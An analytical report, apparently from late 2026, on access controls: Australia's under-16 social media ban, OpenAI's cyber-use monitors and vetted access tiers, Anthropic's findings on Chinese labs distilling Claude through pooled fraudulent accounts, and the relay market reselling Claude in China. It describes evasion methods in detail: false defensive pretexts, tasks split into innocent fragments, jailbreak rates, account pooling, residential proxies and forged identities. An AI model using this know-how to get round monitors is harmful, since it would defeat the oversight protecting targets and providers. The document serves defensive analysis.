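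In the first three months, more under-16 accounts survived because checks were missing or trivial than because users evaded them skilfully. Users did give false information, but mostly in the easiest way, by entering a false age.

### Enforcement since March

In March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and expected to decide on enforcement action by the middle of the year (Mediaweek, *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice*, 2026). In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand internal documents, including from companies that supply age checks (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By 20 October eSafety was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services, according to the communications minister,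 Anika Wells, but it had not yet filed one.

Over the same period, Meta reported removing access to more Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. The total it reported rose from more than 750,000 in August to 1,536,000 by 6 December. Meta credited measures including "proactive AI enforcement", easier reporting for parents and stronger blocks on repeat sign-ups (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026)).

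The doubling shows that Meta had left many accounts in place earlier or that children kept opening new ones, and probably both. Measuring the accuracy of the inference would require the number of under-16 accounts that Meta's system examined and passed, and the number of older users it wrongly restricted. Meta's totals include neither figure, and they don't separate accounts that AI found from those that parents reported. If a child opened three accounts in succession and Meta removed each one, the total would rise by three, even though the child might already be using a fourth.

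A later survey suggests that the extra removals had not yet changed much for teenagers. Researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, seven months after the ban began, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Fewer than half (60) recalled a platform asking them to verify their age. The teenagers' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and the survey came before much of the increase in Meta's removals.

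The industry association wants regulators to require 90% accuracy at first and 95% within a year or two. Where children are a small minority, a classifier with 90% accuracy can wrongly flag more older users than it catches children. For example, if a platform had 1,000 users under 16 and 20,000 older ones, a classifier that is right 90% of the time for both groups would catch 900 children and wrongly flag 2,000 older users. Those older users would need a way to prove their age, and children would then have a reason to try to get around that check.

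eSafety's new powers could help fill the gap in the evidence. It can demand companies' internal documents and question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). Records of which accounts a classifier scored, which ones it passed and which of those later turned out to belong to children would show whether the unasked half had escaped a working gate or never encountered one.

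## OpenAI's controls on cybersecurity use

Unlike an age gate, which tries to establish a fact that a birth certificate could settle, a control on cybersecurity use has to judge a user's intent, which no document records. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the same answer serves both purposes. Security professionals also do much of what criminals do. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems to show where they are weak, and only the client's permission makes this legal.

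The conversation rarely contains proof of that permission, so a provider relies on the account's history, what its owner says the work is for and, increasingly, proof of the owner's identity.

### A false purpose in the 2025 espionage campaign

A user can misreport their purpose in a single sentence. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a spying operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

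The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful requests, but by the company's estimate Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 because the attack was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. The false purpose had worked on a model that received the operation in pieces, but it failed once Anthropic looked at the activity as a whole. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded. This account comes from Anthropic, which can't know how many similar campaigns it missed.

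### How OpenAI's system began

GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A model at that level removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but couldn't rule it out.

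Two programs monitored what users asked and what the model did. A fast classifier picked out content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judged how dangerous it was. The reasoning model looked for "high-risk dual use", such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, which defenders also need. It also looked for harmful actions, such as stealing data from someone else's systems.

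Flagged requests were handled by GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Flags also accumulated as strikes against the account, and human experts reviewed some high-risk cases. Penalties ranged from a warning to a ban.

All logged-in users started with access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Users who frequently did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep that access. Verification didn't permit harmful actions, and verified users who kept requesting them could also lose access.

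Whether an account faced an identity check therefore depended heavily on how often it triggered the monitor. An attacker who needed help only once might never face a check, whereas a penetration tester could face one in an ordinary week. Account pooling would also help the attacker, because each account would trigger the monitor less often.

Counting strikes protects people from an occasional mistake by the monitor, but it does less for people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose an account loses access after three flags in 100 sessions (OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, so these numbers are invented). A developer whose innocent sessions each have a 1% chance of being flagged would have about an 8% chance of losing access. For a developer who builds login systems and whose innocent sessions each have a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of losing access would be about 88%.

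OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses. But the experts had labelled only 37.1% of the flagged prompts and 24.1% of the flagged responses as dangerous. OpenAI says it accepted the false alarms to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

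Those percentages may not hold in everyday use. Most everyday coding is easier to classify than the test examples, which should reduce the share of false alarms. But dangerous requests are also rarer, which increases it.

### What developers complained of

In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying subscriber describes how Codex suddenly became slower on 12 February. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI had initially included a notice about rerouting only in a test version of Codex's command-line tool, and promised to add it to the other versions within days.

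Silent rerouting makes it harder for attackers to learn which requests trigger the monitor. But honest developers who are rerouted don't know why their results have got worse, so they can't appeal. OpenAI's notices fix this, but they give attackers the same feedback.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post, collects complaints from Codex's public issue tracker. The monitor had flagged someone redesigning a user interface, someone optimising a machine-learning model for a competition, and someone working on a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company of taking back access with "false triggers about cybersecurity". Some of the February flags reportedly came from a software bug, which OpenAI later fixed, rather than from the classifier.

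We can't estimate a false rejection rate from these complaints, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post. OpenAI expected its measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. Even if so, a few groups of users could still have had constant trouble, since the flags would concentrate on people who work with passwords, networks or malware. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading labs' models.

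False flags also teach honest users to adjust their behaviour. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces a notice suggesting that users try rephrasing their request if the flag seems wrong. A developer who does so will probably explain the defensive purpose more carefully. An attacker can write the same explanation, so the more often honest users have to include one, the less it distinguishes them from attackers.

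### Account-level against request-level checks

OpenAI's planned move to request-level checks would reduce the burden on honest users. If the monitor misjudged a developer, they would get one weaker answer and could carry on with the next task, without handing over an identity document to get the better model back. OpenAI acknowledged that Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone".

When a system judges each request separately, an attacker loses very little by failing. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about 10 hours developing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of tasks in a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each. A system that counts flags can stop an account well before the 200th try. The institute was testing the monitor, so its result doesn't show how far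 a real attacker would get before a ban.

OpenAI's other testers needed much longer. They spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work across six sample requests and found six complete ones, about one every 230 hours. OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups spent more time and found none. The effort needed to evade the controls therefore depends a great deal on who is trying, as it did among the phone users in the Kenyan experiment.

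Request-level checks are also weak against an operation split into innocent-looking parts, like the one Anthropic described. If the operators spread those parts over several accounts, OpenAI would have to link the accounts to see the whole operation.

By November 2026 OpenAI was using both approaches. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the rules for its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain also face request-level blocks. These additional blocks make sense because an account-level check has less evidence to use when the provider keeps no record of past conversations.

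A single API account can also represent thousands of people. A company can attach a separate identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can suspend only the user who caused the flags, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, so honest companies have a strong reason to label their users. An attacker would prefer a company that doesn't, but would lose access with everyone else there if OpenAI suspended it.

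The API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so they can't show how far OpenAI carried out its original plan. But the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that with GPT-5.6, a user's behaviour could trigger an automated review of their other conversations and, in some cases, a manual review leading to a ban. OpenAI's current help pages for Codex and the API mention both rerouted requests and temporary limits on access. OpenAI seems to have added request-level checks and kept account-level ones.

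### From verified individuals to vetted organisations

During 2026 OpenAI also built more permissive models and required stricter vetting for access to them. By April it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI launched its wider cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May and added two access tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

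| 2026 | Form of access | Who could get it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access | Verified individuals and approved company teams | Let flagged users return to GPT-5.3-Codex |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals, and analysis of programs without their source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Permissive help with authorised attacks on live systems |
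| August | Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Removed the system-level blocks around GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | Daybreak Red | Separately approved users | Access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less |

In May OpenAI illustrated the difference between the levels with a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of an attack. With Trusted Access, it wrote one but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and not significantly more capable, so the vetting affected which requests the model would accept more than how capable it was.

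The gap between the August tiers is wider. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0%.

Someone who gets Blue access by deception therefore gains almost nothing on that test. They may still gain something useful, since the test covers only advanced requests, and a working attack on a published flaw is valuable to anyone who can find unpatched systems. But OpenAI has kept the most permissive models away from people whose only credential is their own identity.

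OpenAI has since tightened access further. In August it said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had access as an exception. Blue also no longer reduced refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates its latest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, as "Critical", the level above High. Organisations need separate approval to use it through the API and must send requests from network addresses registered in advance.

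Independent researchers bear much of the burden of these restrictions, because even skilled ones may have only a passport and a good reputation to show OpenAI, whereas a company can show its contracts and security team. An attacker has to impersonate or infiltrate an approved organisation, which is harder than passing an identity check but may give access to a much more useful model.

### When hardware keys became compulsory

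OpenAI also requires individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. This requirement began on 1 June 2026 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models*, but on 1 September according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

The 1 June and 1 September deadlines belong to different requirements. In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, OpenAI said that individuals using the most permissive cyber models would have to turn on a stricter sign-in setting from 1 June. That setting disabled passwords but accepted both hardware keys and software passkeys (sign-in credentials that a phone or computer can store). On 10 August, OpenAI said that all individual Daybreak accounts would need a hardware key from 1 September,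 and its help page at the time gave the same deadline.

OpenAI then allowed another month. According to its November help pages, existing individual members must meet the requirement by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. OpenAI doesn't explain the extension in those pages. That deadline is the best available date for when hardware keys became compulsory for existing members. OpenAI says new applicants must register a key before starting identity verification. Organisations follow separate rules.

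A hardware key mainly protects against account theft. An attacker who tricks a member into revealing a password, or breaks into their email, still can't sign in without the device. The key also makes lending an account less convenient, because the owner has to hand it over or sign in on the borrower's behalf. But it does little to stop an owner who wants to share access. A member could sign in with the key and then forward other people's requests through their own account. OpenAI prohibits sharing, reselling or proxying access, but it has to detect such use by other means.

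Honest members also have to buy the key, and they could lose it. Account recovery includes a 48-hour wait, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass these rules, because if they could, a thief could get into an account by posing as a member who had lost a key.

### What proof of identity adds

A ban does little if the user can open another account with a new email address. When access requires a verified identity, a banned user must find someone else to pass the check or get a convincing false document. Some people sell that service (see the section on resale), but it costs more than an email address. Verification also gives investigators a name to start from, which should deter people who have a career or a clean record to protect. Identity checks make the behavioural gate more effective because strikes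 matter more to someone who can't easily start again.

These benefits are probably smaller against a foreign intelligence service. A state can supply real people with genuine documents, or set up a company that looks like a security firm. Being identified also matters less to someone whose government won't prosecute them. This is an inference, since the accounts of the 2025 campaign don't show how its operators would have responded to an identity check.

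Even a genuine document can't show what its holder intends, or whether the owner of a target system has agreed to a test. OpenAI asks for legal attestations and restricts members to approved uses, but an attestation is still only the user's word, so the company continues to monitor verified accounts. It can see less in some arrangements, such as when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Help Net Security reported in April that the more permissive models might come with limits in such cases.

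Verification also produces errors. In August 2026, several members lost access to Daybreak Blue without warning. One of them, writing in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had used it for more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical issue and told the member to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing access one day after OpenAI's welcome email.

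OpenAI later said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologised. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the fault cut off members who qualified or had earlier approved members who didn't, a mistake the removals then corrected. In August OpenAI offered no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November some users could try again, though support staff still couldn't override a decision.

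None of the OpenAI documents and news reports discussed here describes a stolen, lent or sold Trusted Access account. The closest public case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of testers in April 2026. A small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model.

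Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The contractor's employee presumably had a genuine identity and a legitimate job, so a better document check would not have stopped the group. A hardware key might have stopped it, unless the employee was willing to help. The group also reportedly avoided using the model for cybersecurity work, so a monitor for suspicious cyber activity would have had little to flag.

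## Networks of fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

The controls described so far mostly judge one account at a time. An organisation with thousands of accounts can keep the activity on each one unremarkable, and Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI laboratories of doing this to copy Claude's abilities. The method, called distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic considers it illicit when a competitor covertly distils Claude.

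Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory has to hide its identity and location to use Claude. It usually does so through a relay, a service that resells access to a model by forwarding customers' requests through accounts the service controls. Relays also sell to ordinary users, which the next section covers.

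### The three campaigns reported in February 2026

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, and uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions |
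| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a laboratory can use such grades to train its own model.

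Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence by comparing network addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories, and it used the same report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. The Hacker News's coverage of the accusations included no response from any of the three. When Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign in September, Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's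 *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### How account pooling hides the total

Account pooling means spreading one or more people's usage over a set of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but a developer with a coding agent could plausibly reach 670 within days, because the agent sends the model a new request at nearly every step.

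Suppose a provider stops any account that sends more than 1,000 requests in a day. A laboratory that wants a million requests a day needs 1,000 accounts. If the provider lowers the limit to 100, the laboratory needs 10,000 accounts, and the limit also interrupts many honest developers. A stricter limit makes copying more expensive, but it doesn't cap how much a laboratory can collect.

Anthropic found one relay that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so an account's history could consist largely of other people's ordinary work. Relays also divided traffic between Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so each company saw only part of it.

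When Anthropic banned an account, the relay replaced it with a new one. At 100 bans a day, clearing the network's 20,000 accounts would have taken 200 days even without replacements.

The load on each account varied widely in later campaigns, according to figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
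|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages are rough, since some accounts surely made more requests than others and some may also have carried other customers' traffic. Still, a limit strict enough to catch an account that makes six requests a day would also catch a large share of ordinary users.

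Moonshot's requests also had natural content. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A classifier for artificial prompts would probably have missed these requests because they came from real people asking about real work.

The operators could also redirect traffic quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that someone controlled the traffic centrally, but weaker evidence about how fast a laboratory can recover from a ban, because MiniMax was switching to a better model and had not lost its accounts. Alibaba's case is more direct evidence about recovery. When Anthropic banned its pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted"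 its traffic to a second pool, though Anthropic doesn't say how long that took.

### A test of defences that remember earlier requests

A monitor that tracks a user's past requests should catch some misuse that a filter on single requests misses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps a provider detect someone who splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Their paper, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, covers dangerous requests rather than distillation.

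The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. They selected questions that safety-trained models refused and that weak models usually got wrong. The detectors had to distinguish fragments of these questions from fragments of related questions that leading models answer.

The paper scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

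| Detector | What it judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a small safety classifier | Single requests | 0.60 |
| The same classifier, trained on examples of the attack | Single requests | 0.76 |
| The same trained classifier | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | Without the user's history | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

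Memory helped the larger model much more than the small one, probably because the larger model was better at connecting separate fragments. Even with memory, split-up tasks remained harder to detect than ordinary jailbreak prompts, on which the trained small classifier scored 0.89.

The monitor's performance also depended on which requests it kept. A simple version kept only a user's latest requests, fewer than 100, so an attacker could displace the revealing ones by asking harmless questions. Brown and colleagues' better version gave every request a harm score and kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones, however old they were. A second model evaluated those together to determine whether to block the user. Even so, mixing harmless requests with harmful ones substantially raised the false alarm rate for every classifier the researchers tried.

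This test used simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The harmless users asked about subjects close to the dangerous subjects, so most real customers would be easier to recognise as harmless. But real attackers are much rarer than they were in the test, which increases the share of alarms that are false.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account or some other lasting identifier. Account pooling breaks this assumption. If an attacker sends one suspicious request from each of 30 accounts, the monitor has to evaluate each request alone, whereas it could evaluate all 30 together if they came from one account.

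The researchers reply that changing accounts costs money and may itself look unusual. They also point out that Anthropic could still ban accounts in the 2025 espionage campaign. They suggest that providers that want to use this kind of memory adopt stronger identity or payment checks, so that accounts are harder to throw away.

Distillation is also hard to detect because it need not involve any harmful request. If the laboratory is collecting Claude's answers to ordinary coding questions, a list of an account's 30 most dangerous prompts may contain nothing suspicious. The monitor would have to look for signs of data collection, which are clearest across many accounts.

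### What the accounts had in common

Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts partly by their synchronised traffic. The accounts followed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the load across them. Detecting these signs requires comparing accounts with each other. A family may use one payment card for two accounts, but the same card on 200 accounts is hard to explain innocently.

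The wording of requests was another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that, but the laboratories sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

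Links between accounts should be harder to remove than unusual behaviour in a single account, although this is an inference from how the pools work. An operator who learns that an account is too active at night can change its schedule. But the operator has to remove links by giving every account its own payment method, network address, timing and style of request, and keeping them separate for as long as the pool exists. A pool of 20,000 accounts contains about 200 million pairs, and a shared detail in any pair could expose a connection. The operator also can't see which connections the provider has noticed.

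Some of the links between accounts come from the pool's purpose. Central control lets an operator replace banned accounts and redirect traffic within a day, but the accounts then tend to show similar timing. A laboratory that wants thousands of examples of one skill has to keep asking for that skill. It can vary the wording, but if it varies the tasks too much, it no longer collects the data it wants.

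Operators try to hide the links between their accounts. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Anthropic still connected the accounts, but it can report only the campaigns it finds, so the published cases can't show what share of pools this kind of detection catches.

A provider that links accounts could also mistake a group of honest users for a pool of fraudulent accounts and ban hundreds of people at once. For example, students on the same course may paste in the same assignment, an office may send all its traffic from one network address, and an app may attach the same instructions to every customer's request. Anthropic publishes no rate for such mistakes. It says that relays often use stolen API keys. The suspicious traffic then comes through a genuine customer's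 account, and a ban would hit the victim of the theft.

### From February to September

In its February report, Anthropic said it had built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added.

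The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The five with published totals had about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. Better detection may account for part of the increase, and the periods differ between laboratories, but the earlier defences did not stop large-scale copying.

Late detection also makes a ban less effective, because a ban can't recover the outputs that a laboratory has already saved. Anthropic caught MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but still counted more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected in these campaigns.

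By September Anthropic had started trying to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together, so that the operator has no time to move traffic from banned accounts to surviving ones. It can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide proof. Like OpenAI with Codex, Anthropic uses a behavioural gate to decide who must pass a credential gate. A relay then needs a supply of people or identity documents as well as email addresses and payment cards.

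Another of Anthropic's changes works without identifying the copier. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, so a saved transcript is less useful for training another model. However, honest users also see less of how the model reached its answer.

At least one laboratory switched to other models after meeting stronger safeguards. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards weakened the results, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker, which is unusually direct evidence that Fable's safeguards displaced the copying to other models.

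Laboratories can also get Claude's outputs without running accounts. According to Anthropic, intermediaries logged their own customers' conversations with Claude, and SenseTime bought the transcripts from data vendors. Those customers may have been using Claude for ordinary reasons. Checks on their behaviour would not have detected the copying, because it happened after Claude had answered.

### Joint action and the White House memo

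When a campaign spreads its traffic across several companies, each has a reason to share what it sees. In February, OpenAI told members of a US House committee that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil models from OpenAI and other US laboratories (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Google disclosed that it had disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning abilities, which involved more than 100,000 prompts.

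In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The report relied on unnamed sources. Shared information could help a company recognise a pool of accounts that a competitor had already banned, but there is no public count of how many have been caught this way.

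On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal department and agency heads a memo on the subject. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (quoted in Asia Times). He named no companies. His description fits Anthropic's February figures but may partly rest on the same evidence, so it adds little independent confirmation.

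In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on the copying of US models. The agencies described traffic that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked the first, and resellers whose systems hid the metadata that would identify a user. The advisory has at least one wrong date. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

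The agencies advised AI companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A relay could avoid the second check by ageing its accounts first. The agencies also suggested subtly altering answers when a company suspects distillation. This would make the stolen data less useful, but like the silent rerouting in Codex, it would also give worse answers to honest customers flagged by mistake.

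In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries (summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the US campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission, which the argument about common practice doesn't address.

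Some US lawmakers want penalties that go beyond account bans. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April would create a public list of entities responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A company can't escape a sanction by opening a new account, but it may still be able to act under another name. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax to set up its own relay, which offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

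## The market in resold accounts and jailbroken access

The relays that Chinese laboratories used to copy Claude also serve students, hobbyists and software companies. Qian described this wider market in May 2026 in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Customers usually pay far less than Anthropic charges for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use.

Many buyers simply want a better coding tool. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Buyers pay the relay to disguise their location and keep the account from being flagged, so they don't need to know how to do either themselves.

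### From account seller to developer

Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain that starts with several kinds of supplier. Account merchants register Claude accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Phone-verification services supply the foreign numbers needed at sign-up, and card merchants supply a way to pay from abroad. Others provide identities, using AI-generated documents and faces or recruiting real people to complete a check. A few technical specialists study Anthropic's software to spot changes in its detection.

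The relay operator buys from these suppliers and runs a server outside China, so Anthropic sees the relay's network address instead of the customer's. The operator also tries to replace accounts before Anthropic flags them. Customers, who pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, include individual developers, companies and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

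*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a further layer of "account pools", which combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and supply them to relays. The accounts come from AI companies and from consumer apps built on AI models. Resellers can also send traffic through a shop's customer-support chatbot if it has no strict limits. An AI company's sign-up checks do not stop access from leaking through its business customers.

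According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain available to the next. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports independent evidence of this specialisation from the security company Team Cymru. A popular open-source program for running relays lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to models, seven that sell residential proxies and two that sell AI accounts.

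The trade is fairly open. *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published by The Information, cites an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

### Did each control create its own evasion business?

Qian argues that every control US AI companies have added "has produced a corresponding layer of evasion infrastructure". We can roughly test this claim using the dates of Anthropic's controls.

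| Control | When | Matching evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign phone number, payment card and billing address | Before September 2025 | Rented phone numbers and virtual cards |
| Ban on companies majority-owned from unsupported regions | September 2025 | Relays and shell companies |
| Identity document and live selfie for selected users | April 2026 | Forged documents, AI-generated faces and recruited people |
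| Wider detection of accounts that break the rules | August and September 2026 | Replacement accounts |

The evidence for the first row is strong, since several investigators have found these suppliers at work. Anthropic's controls did not create the suppliers, because people who sold fake social media accounts were already using rented phone numbers years before Claude existed. The suppliers could easily add a new customer.

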